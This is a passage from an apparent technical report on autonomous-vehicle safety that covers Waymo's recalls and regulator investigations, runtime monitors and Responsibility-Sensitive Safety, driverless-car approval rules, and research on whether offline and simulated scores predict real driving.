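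On 13 May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 reports of unexpected driving by Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) classifies 17 of them as crashes, none with injuries. Some cars had hit parked vehicles, gates and chains, and others had driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones.

Waymo's later recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025), describes 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributed them to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, but gave no more specific cause. It had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. According to Waymo, a release dated 7 November 2024 greatly reduced the risk and reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 1,212 vehicles, on 12 May 2025, more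 than four months after it finished installing the release.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025 without further action (Chiem, 2025, *Feds End Probe Into Waymo Self-Driving Cars*). By then the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

These collisions could hardly have changed the result of a comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Even with all 16 barrier collisions added, Waymo's rate would be 1.60 per million miles, 61 percent below the human rate. But a car that doesn't reliably stop for a chain has a specific fault, and engineers can fix it only if they look at this kind of object separately.

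The school-bus fault did not show up in the crash rate. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals end. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove on too early. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the way and moved it.

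Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 18 million miles between the broad rollout in mid-September and the end of the fix without the fault adding to the crash count.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In the meantime, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as requested in a letter that cited 19 incidents in Austin.

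The incidents continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency replaced its earlier investigation with this query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

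New driving software alone might not have prevented one of the later incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote employee a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

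Five other vehicles passed that bus. A policy cloned from their drivers would have learned to pass it too, and a comparison with average behaviour on that street would have made the Waymo look normal. A safety case needs a separate claim that the car waits for the bus, whether a person or the software makes the final decision.

The school-bus fault resembles a newer one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. With both faults, a usually sensible rule could override a more important one. Testing each rule alone would probably miss this, so developers should test situations in which the rules conflict.

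### Monitors, fallbacks and distance rules

The remote employee's wrong answer made the system less reliable than its driving software had been a moment earlier. Other parts can make a system more reliable than its learned policy. For example, a runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the policy's planned actions as the car drives. It can reject a plan that looks dangerous and start a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking or pulling over. The NTSB notes that a system at Waymo's level of automation should be able to reach a safe stop without human help.

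Suppose that once every 1,000 miles, a policy makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and a monitor catches 99 percent of these mistakes. The car would then crash once every 100,000 miles. But if the monitor uses the same detector as the policy, it can't catch mistakes that begin with a missed pedestrian. If those are a tenth of all the mistakes, and the monitor still catches 99 percent of the rest, the car will crash about once every 9,200 miles. A monitor with its own sensors would help much more.

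False alarms can also cause crashes. If the monitor brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles, and one in 100 of these stops causes a rear-end crash, it adds one crash every 100,000 miles. This would double the crash rate of the car with the 99 percent monitor. The developer therefore has to test the complete car, including its false alarms.

A monitor also needs a definition of danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

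d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the following car's speed, v_f is the lead car's speed, and ρ is the following car's response time. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The lead car never brakes harder than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

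For two cars at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 m. The learned policy is unrestricted while the gap is larger than this. Once the gap is smaller, the car has to begin braking within the response time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that cars following these rules along a lane do not collide. It also derived monitors from the model to check whether simulated cars behaved as the model assumed.

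The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the road is wet and the following car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 36 m to avoid a collision, and 26 m is no longer enough. If the lead car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far faster than it could by braking, and the necessary gap grows to nearly 40 m. The following car must also measure the gap and both speeds correctly, and it can't apply the rule to a vehicle it hasn't detected.

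Safety under RSS also depends on other drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the promise of RSS as zero accidents if all cars follow its rules. When only one car follows them, another driver can still cut in too closely and cause a crash, although RSS would assign responsibility to that driver.

A distance rule alone would not have solved either of Waymo's problems. It can't help when the car fails to detect a chain, and a car can pass a stopped school bus while keeping a safe distance from every vehicle. The school bus case needs a separate traffic-law check, which depends on the car reliably recognizing the bus's lights and stop arm.

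### What the law requires in November 2026

New UN rules make the safety case a central part of vehicle approval. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two versions on 24 June 2026. Countries that apply the first, which the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists as regulation number 185, recognise one another's approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, does not provide for mutual recognition. It falls under a separate agreement whose members include the US, Canada and China.

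The manufacturer has to show that its car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explained before the vote that this requires a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which the relevant authority can review. The drafts relied more on these documents and on monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record of the forum's March meeting. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers have to prove that their simulators are credible, report on performance after release and store safety-relevant data.

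WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UN official told AFP he expected January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The later date is more likely for Regulation 185, because under that agreement countries have six months to object to a new regulation.

The EU adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management system, the traffic scenarios its safety concept must address, the validation of its simulation tools, and the data it must report once the vehicles are in use.

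In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard close to the UN's. Its safety principles must ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government says it plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

US regulators act mainly after a car is in service. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no federal rule requires NHTSA to approve a safety case before a driverless car enters service, though some states, including California, require permits. Companies must report certain crashes. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Once a manufacturer has notified the agency of a safety defect, it may not sell affected vehicles until it has fixed them, as NHTSA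 reminded Waymo after the gates recall.

The US voted for the UN's Global Technical Regulation, but that vote does not make it US law. NHTSA had asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* how the UN text might relate to future domestic rules.

### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

A company can write a safety argument to justify a launch it has already decided on. UL 4600 lets the developer define what "safe" means, as Koopman and Widen point out, although the developer then has to argue that the car meets that definition. A document with hundreds of claims may also discourage people from checking them.

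In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a long service record was safe. An independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly.

Advocates of safety cases answer that reviewers should be independent of the developer, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser. Independence helps only if reviewers have the expertise, time and authority to reject the case. They also need the raw evidence, so they can look for failures the developer left out. The UN rules let an authority review the safety case, which is better than leaving approval to the company. It is not yet known how carefully authorities will use this power.

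Measurable indicators are a stronger answer because they can show that a developer's claim is wrong. They work best when the developer has to commit, before release, to the indicators and to the result that would make it withdraw a claim. Otherwise it can wait for the results and choose whichever figure looks good.

Waymo's citation count is a weak indicator of this kind. Schools are closed for much of the summer, and some violations go unnoticed because not every bus has cameras like those on the bus in Austin. A better indicator would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which a Waymo drove on before the signals ended. Waymo could calculate this share from its own recordings, but outsiders cannot calculate it from the public record. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA treats even the total number of incidents as confidential.

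## Whether offline scores predict how a policy drives

Anyone who uses offline scores as evidence in a safety case assumes that a policy with a better score also drives better. Researchers test this by scoring a group of policies on recorded data, running the same policies in a simulator, and comparing the results. Some studies found almost no relationship and others found a strong one, largely because they used different scores and compared different kinds of policies.

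### Forty-five steering networks in CARLA

In their 2018 study, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA. They varied the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the cameras, the depth of the network and the training method. They saved each network at 11 points during training and tested every version offline and on 25 trips to a destination. The networks controlled only the steering. The program that had produced the training data controlled the throttle and brake, so the study did not test whether the networks would brake too late.

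The main results come from a town and weather absent from the training data, and include only the half of the versions with the best offline scores. Ignoring its sign, the correlation between squared error and success rate was 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring 0.39 gives the share of the variation in success rate that a straight line can explain, only about 15 percent.

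Changing the validation data improved the correlation more than changing the formula did. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the validation drives included random steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when the researchers added images from two cameras facing 30 degrees to either side. A side camera's view resembles what the front camera would show if the car had turned off course, so the score begins to measure how well the policy recovers.

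With the front camera alone, absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. Classifying steering angles as left, straight or right and counting the misclassifications gave 0.65. The researchers also tried weighting errors by speed and adding them up over several steps, which should better approximate how far the car drifts, but neither did better than plain absolute error.

Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips (4 percent) and the other completed 14 (56 percent), a difference too large to be chance. In another pair with similar offline accuracy, one network completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single bad turn ends a trip but barely changes the offline score, which is averaged over thousands of frames.

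Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether a developer could use offline scores to choose between networks. They compared six design choices in two towns, which gave 12 decisions. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in six of them, compared with almost five for a random choice. When they instead counted the frames where the steering was off by more than 10 percent of the recorded angle, the network with the fewest was the best driver in ten. This score was much more useful, but the researchers already knew that it correlated fairly well with driving for these networks.

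Leaving out the worst half of the versions probably lowered the correlations, because similar policies are harder to rank. But developers usually have to choose between policies that are all fairly good. Two of the closed-loop measures, the share of the route a network covered and the distance it drove between infractions, had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other, so no offline score could have predicted both perfectly.

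The study compares recurrent and non-recurrent networks on 1,816 real dashcam videos. At each moment, the networks predicted whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right.

| Network | All moments | Driving straight | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, no memory | 78.0% | 90.0% | 32.4% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 81.8% | 90.2% | 49.3% |
| Fully convolutional network with LSTM | 83.3% | 90.4% | 50.7% |

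The accuracies differ by about five points overall but by 18 on turns, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss most of the benefit of memory. However, these networks were tested only on recordings, where a network with memory can recognise that the driver has already started to turn. Part of the LSTMs' advantage may therefore come from the copying shortcut.

### A planner that ignores other traffic

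In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The planners received an accurate map and the true positions of other road users. The open-loop score measured how closely a planner's path matched the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores rewarded progress, safe gaps and comfort over 15 seconds of driving, and a collision with a vehicle usually reduced them to zero.

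| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, log replay | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned from the car's own motion and the centre line of its route | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned, with a graph of the lanes | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned, with map and traffic | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion | 64 | 73 | 72 |
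| Intelligent Driver Model | Simple rule for following the vehicle ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based paths and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it received no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. The Intelligent Driver Model, which is over two decades old, had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every learned planner.

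Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders. For the six planners in the table, the correlation between the open-loop score and driving performance in reactive traffic is −0.77. Six planners are too few to rule out chance, and much of the disagreement in rank is between learned and rule-based designs. But even among the four learned planners, PlanCNN drove best and had the lowest open-loop score. It doesn't receive the car's own motion as input, and removing that input improved driving in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

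A seventh planner, PDM-Hybrid, had an open-loop score of 84, twice that of PDM-Closed, but the car drove exactly the same way. PDM-Hybrid kept the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's planned path, the only part nuPlan's controller uses, and let a small network adjust the rest. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, in which the open-loop score made up a third of the total.

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that nuPlan's replayed traffic is too aggressive and its reactive traffic too passive. The reactive vehicles also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which could have favoured a planner that uses the same rule. That does not seem to explain the planner's success, because it scored almost as well in replayed traffic.

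### Benchmarks that a car's own motion can nearly solve

A planner can ignore traffic and still predict well if most of the recorded driving is simple. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes that developers often use to compare camera-based planners. The paper's small network, AD-MLP, received 21 numbers describing the car's recent positions, speed, acceleration and navigation command, but no images. Its average displacement error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two planners that use cameras.

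The command revealed part of the path the model had to predict, because the benchmark sets it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moves more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds. Without the command, AD-MLP's error was 0.35 m.

AD-MLP had a higher collision rate than VAD (0.19 percent against 0.14), but the difference was only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The usual collision test was also too coarse to measure such a small difference. It divided the road into half-metre squares and wrongly flagged the human driver's path as a collision in about 2 percent of samples. Zhai and colleagues call their network, AD-MLP, an impractical toy.

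In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment without the past positions and with a finer collision test. They also measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
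| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, the same but with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD, without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

A policy that always drove straight ahead at a constant speed had a lower displacement error than UniAD without the car's motion as an input, but it crossed the road edge more than four times as often. Its displacement error could be this low because 73.9 percent of the dataset is straight driving. When VAD was given blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its displacement error rose by only 9 cm.

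On the road-edge test, UniAD moves ahead of both VAD and the network without cameras. Li and colleagues also found that improving one offline measure can make another worse. In their test, an optional final step in UniAD that moves its planned path away from other road users cut the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72 to 7.83 percent.

Neither study let the planners drive. *DriveE2E* (2025) did so in a simulator with scenes based on real traffic, and AD-MLP succeeded on only 1 percent of its routes. It also had the highest displacement error of the five models tested, which was not the case on nuScenes. The researchers argue that open-loop scores remain useful when the scenes are varied and difficult enough. Their results support using these scores to expose a planner that can't see the road, but five models are too few to show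 that displacement error can rank the better ones.

### When more data improves prediction faster than safety

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied what happens as one design receives more training data. They collected about four million recorded demonstrations, more than 30,000 hours of real driving, and trained versions of their policy on between 10,000 and all four million. The average displacement error closely followed

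error = 0.6833 · X⁻⁰·¹⁸⁸

where X is the amount of data and the error is on a normalised scale. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.188), or about 40, times as much data. Between the smallest and largest training sets, the fitted error falls by about two thirds.

The policies then drove in 100 scenes reconstructed from recordings. The scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but their gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly.

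This seems to conflict with Waymo's scaling study, in which simulated failures kept falling as log loss fell. Unlike Waymo's models, Zheng and colleagues' policy had to interpret camera images and laser measurements, which may explain some of the disagreement.

How each study defined good driving may matter just as much. Waymo's failure count includes progress relative to the human driver as well as collisions, and the progress measures in Zheng and colleagues' tests also kept improving. Both results could therefore be right if extra training keeps bringing a policy closer to human pace while its safety improves more slowly.

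Zheng and colleagues' evidence for a slowdown is limited. They acknowledge that the open-loop and closed-loop scenes do not match. The test could also easily miss a real improvement, because if a policy crashed in 10 of the 100 scenes, its crash rate would have a standard error of three percentage points. The study gives good reason to doubt that safety improves as fast as prediction, but it cannot establish how much more slowly safety improves.

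For one rare type of lane change, the researchers increased the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836 while keeping the training set the same size. Displacement error in that situation fell by 33 percent. If the general formula applied there, getting the same gain by adding more of everything would take about eight times as much data overall. This was another open-loop result, so it does not show that the car would also make the manoeuvre more safely.

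### Consistent forecasts and uncertain frames

Some driving systems use a learned model only to forecast how other road users will move, and a separate planner then chooses the car's path. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more accurate forecasts improve driving in such systems. The researchers combined several forecasting models with two planners and ran them in log replay on 50 nuPlan scenes that required interaction with other road users, such as merges and pedestrian crossings.

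One planner uses only the most likely forecast, while the other plans for several possible futures and delays committing to one. With the second, more cautious planner, MTR-Mini had the best driving score of any learned model, although it ranked only fifth for forecast accuracy. It has 86 percent fewer parameters than the full MTR model, and its collision rate was 2 percent compared with MTR's 8 percent. But the test had only 50 scenes, so the difference is one collision against four and could easily be chance.

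The choice of planner made a clearer difference. Given perfect forecasts, the simple planner still collided in six scenes, while the cautious one collided in one. The simple planner also struggled with forecasts that changed from moment to moment. A displacement error that scores each forecast separately cannot measure this inconsistency.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, looked for a better offline score for complete driving policies. On longer and more complicated CARLA routes than Codevilla and colleagues had used, they found an even weaker relationship between offline error and driving. They then gave more weight to frames where the policy was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the policy several times on the same frame, each time with different parts of the network switched off at random, and calculated the variance u of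 its outputs. The new score is

weighted error = Σₜ βₜ · average over frames of [uᵢ^γ · ℓₜ(aᵢ, âᵢ)]

where the ℓₜ are ordinary losses, such as absolute and squared error, βₜ is the weight on each loss, and γ controls how much uncertainty matters. With γ = 1, a frame with 100 times the variance counts 100 times as much.

Aich and colleagues report that this raised the correlation with driving by more than 13 percent over earlier offline scores, and by a larger margin in tests with a small remote-controlled car. The approach is attractive because it needs no labels for other vehicles or road edges. But the researchers tuned the weights βₜ, so a fair test requires policies not used in the tuning. The score also gives little weight to confident mistakes. For example, a policy with the inertia problem may predict no throttle with high confidence when the car is stopped at a green light.

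### NAVSIM compared with Bench2Drive

Yang and colleagues cite Zhao and co-workers, who attribute the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results to a shift in what the policy observes and to a training objective that differs from good driving. NAVSIM's rule-based score mainly addresses the mismatch in objectives. To test whether this score is a better predictor of how a policy drives, Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They found complete results for eight methods.

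| Method | NAVSIM score | Collision term | Progress term | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

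The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score is 0.90, and the two benchmarks put 25 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order. This is strong evidence that the NAVSIM score is informative about driving, even across different designs. With only eight methods, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues also note that the driving score can vary by about five points between runs of the same policy, enough to reverse some neighbouring ranks.

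For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven methods, but the figures they list give about −0.14. Neither value is statistically significant, so their conclusion that displacement error is an unreliable guide still holds. The correlation also depends heavily on one method, TCP, which had by far the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, the correlation is about +0.37, so methods with larger errors tended to drive slightly better.

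NAVSIM's collision term, the one most directly related to safety, was a much weaker predictor of the driving score than the whole NAVSIM score. Its rank correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the progress term. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation, because five of the eight methods have collision terms between 98.3 and 98.6, and with about 12,000 test scenes, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.1.

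Offline collision checks may still be useful, because the driving score depends on much more than collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision term but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say these scores follow a protocol that reports slow driving separately, so something else must explain at least part of the difference. A better test would compare offline collisions with collisions per kilometre in the simulator.

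The eight methods in this comparison differ in design, sensors and training data, so the comparison does not contradict Waymo's result for a single design. Scores on the two benchmarks could correlate strongly across these methods because more capable teams do well on both. The correlation does not show that raising one policy's NAVSIM score will make that policy drive better.

### Ranking policies and certifying one

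An offline score could rank policies perfectly without showing that any of them is safe. Suppose three policies crash once every 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 miles, and the score puts them in the right order. The rank correlation is 1, but the best policy's crash rate is still about 15 times the rate at which the average US vehicle is involved in police-reported crashes. If all three policies crashed a hundred times as often, the correlation would still be 1.

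Fitting a curve to convert offline scores into driving results would be imprecise. A straight line through the results of the eight methods above predicts a new method's driving score only to within about 20 points either way, at 95 percent confidence. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2, for example, differ by 0.4 points on NAVSIM but by 22 on Bench2Drive.

The curve would also have to extend far beyond the data, because even the best of the eight methods failed on 30 percent of Bench2Drive's routes. A relationship found among policies that fail this often may not hold for policies that fail once in hundreds of thousands of miles, because their failures could have quite different causes.

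Counting failures in an offline test gives an absolute failure rate, but only a weak upper limit on the true rate. Suppose a policy had no collisions in 12,000 NAVSIM scenes. With 95 percent confidence, its true collision rate would be below about one in 4,000 scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, which at 30 mph covers a thirtieth of a mile, so the test could rule out only rates above about one collision per 133 miles of similarly difficult driving.

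Guan and colleagues recommend supporting claims about a policy with at least one score on real logs and one closed-loop test in reactive traffic. This is a sensible way to choose which policies to test further. A ranking could also contribute to a release decision if the developer compared a new version with an older one whose crash rate on the road was known. The offline score would then have to detect small differences in safety between similar versions, which is much harder than telling UniAD from SparseDriveV2.

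## Whether results in simulation predict behaviour on the road

A simulated failure rate applies to the road only if the simulation is approximately realistic. The sensor data must resemble those in a real car, other road users must react as real people would, the simulated car must brake and turn like the real one, and scenarios must occur in the same proportions as in real traffic. The last condition depends on the accuracy of the traffic model, which also limits rare-event estimates.

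Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can produce false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality, or false confidence, when it fails to expose real ones. False confidence is worse for a release decision and much harder to check. Suppose a policy fails in a share s of simulated runs. If a share h of those failures would also happen on the road, and a share m of the simulated successes would fail there, then

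real failure rate = s·h + (1 − s)·m

If the simulated crash rate s is one in a million, and one in 100,000 simulated successes would be a crash on the road (m), the true crash rate is about 11 times the simulated rate, even if every simulated crash is real (h = 1). Reproducing simulated crashes on a test track therefore can't validate a low simulated crash rate. The tester would also have to find the rare simulated successes that would be crashes on the road.

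Most published research does not measure whether results in simulation predict behaviour on the road. Of the 235 peer-reviewed studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Their review excluded industrial reports, so companies may have better evidence than it found.

### Rebuilt camera images

A tester can measure sensor realism by comparing a policy's outputs on real and rendered images of the same moment. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) did this with the planners UniAD and VAD on 14 nuScenes sequences. Displacement errors were very similar on both, and collision rates were similar or slightly lower on the rendered images. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports that three planners had similar open-loop results on real images and in scenes rebuilt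 with Gaussian splatting.

However, a policy can behave differently on real and rendered images even when its errors are the same size. If its planned path is 0.4 m left of the human's on the real image and 0.4 m right of it on the rendered image, both errors are 0.4 m but the plans are 0.8 m apart. Comparing the two plans directly would reveal the difference.

Images from the recorded path are also the easiest to render. The software fits its model of the scene to the recorded views and must infer anything the cameras barely saw, such as the far side of a parked van. Its images therefore tend to get worse as the car leaves the path. In the earlier check of NAVSIM's pseudo-simulation, switching to rendered images lowered a policy's score by only 1.3 points on the recorded path, which is a fairly clean measure of image realism there. The further drop of 16.8 points from displaced positions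 combines the difficulty of recovering with any loss of image quality, so the contribution of each is unknown. A tester could separate them by driving a street twice in different lanes, reconstructing the scene from one drive, and comparing the rendered views with real images from the other.

The gap between simulated and real results can also vary with lighting and weather. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a test of an object detector on a proving ground and in two simulators, in which the gap was larger at night and in rain than in daytime. Results from a simulator validated only on sunny recordings would therefore be weak evidence for the earlier claim about yielding to pedestrians on rainy nights.

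Unfamiliar images could also make a good policy look bad. In the AlpaSim tests by Gao and colleagues, four planners that had never trained in the simulator scored zero in at least half of the 433 scenes. One of them, DrivoR, scored 93.7 on NAVSIM. Gao and colleagues caution that these results reflect the gap between training and test conditions as much as the quality of the planners. *Cam2Sim* (2026) could help separate these two effects because it compares a steering network on a real street, in an ordinary simulation of that street and in a version with Gaussian-splat images.

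### Traffic that is realistic on average

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition for models of other road users. The competition is designed to encourage models that fall between replayed traffic, which is too aggressive, and rule-based traffic, which is too accommodating. The paper defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Each entry receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users, updating each one ten times a second in response to the new scene.

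The score compares many simulated futures with the one that really happened. As *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains, the evaluator builds histograms from the simulated futures for features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a collision occurs. It then looks up the probability p that each histogram gives to the recorded value fₜ and averages the logarithms over T time steps:

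feature score = exp[(1/T) Σₜ log p(fₜ)]

The realism score is a weighted sum of the feature scores and ranges from 0 to 1. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), collisions and road departures typically get double weight. The 2025 edition added red-light violations with a weight of only 0.05 (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

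*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that the learned model SMART-R1 scored 0.7855 on the 2025 edition. The organisers change the metrics every year, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress.

A high score is very weak evidence that simulated cars crash at a realistic rate. At 30 mph, the average US vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once in 4.5 million eight-second stretches of driving. If simulated cars crashed 100 times as often, they would still crash in only about one stretch in 45,000. The probability of no collision would fall from 0.9999998 to 0.99998, which would not affect leaderboard rankings.

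The recordings also contain apparent collisions and road departures that are probably labelling errors. According to an analysis cited in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025), a model that drove exactly like the recorded humans but without those events would score 0.72, while one that reproduced them at the recorded frequency would score 0.82. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than the models trained by self-play.

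For safety testing, it is useful to compare real and simulated reactions to danger. A tester could collect recorded cut-ins that left a gap of less than a second, then compare how soon and how hard the real and simulated drivers behind braked. This would still cover only reactions to the cars in the recordings, so it would not show whether the simulator predicts reactions to a new policy that merges more hesitantly.

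### Physics and the controller

Testers check vehicle dynamics by giving the real and simulated cars the same steering and braking commands and comparing their motion. Small errors in the simulated dynamics can change whether a car crashes in simulation. From 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 14 m, but one that brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m. If the simulator assumes the stronger brakes and the real car has the weaker ones, the simulated car stops before reaching a pedestrian 18 m ahead, but the real car hits them.

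The controller between the policy and the car can also cause failures. Gao and colleagues found that AlpaSim's controller follows target positions with no penalty for steering. When a plan requires more braking than the car can deliver, the controller steers instead and spins the car. This explains the spins in the openpilot tests described earlier.

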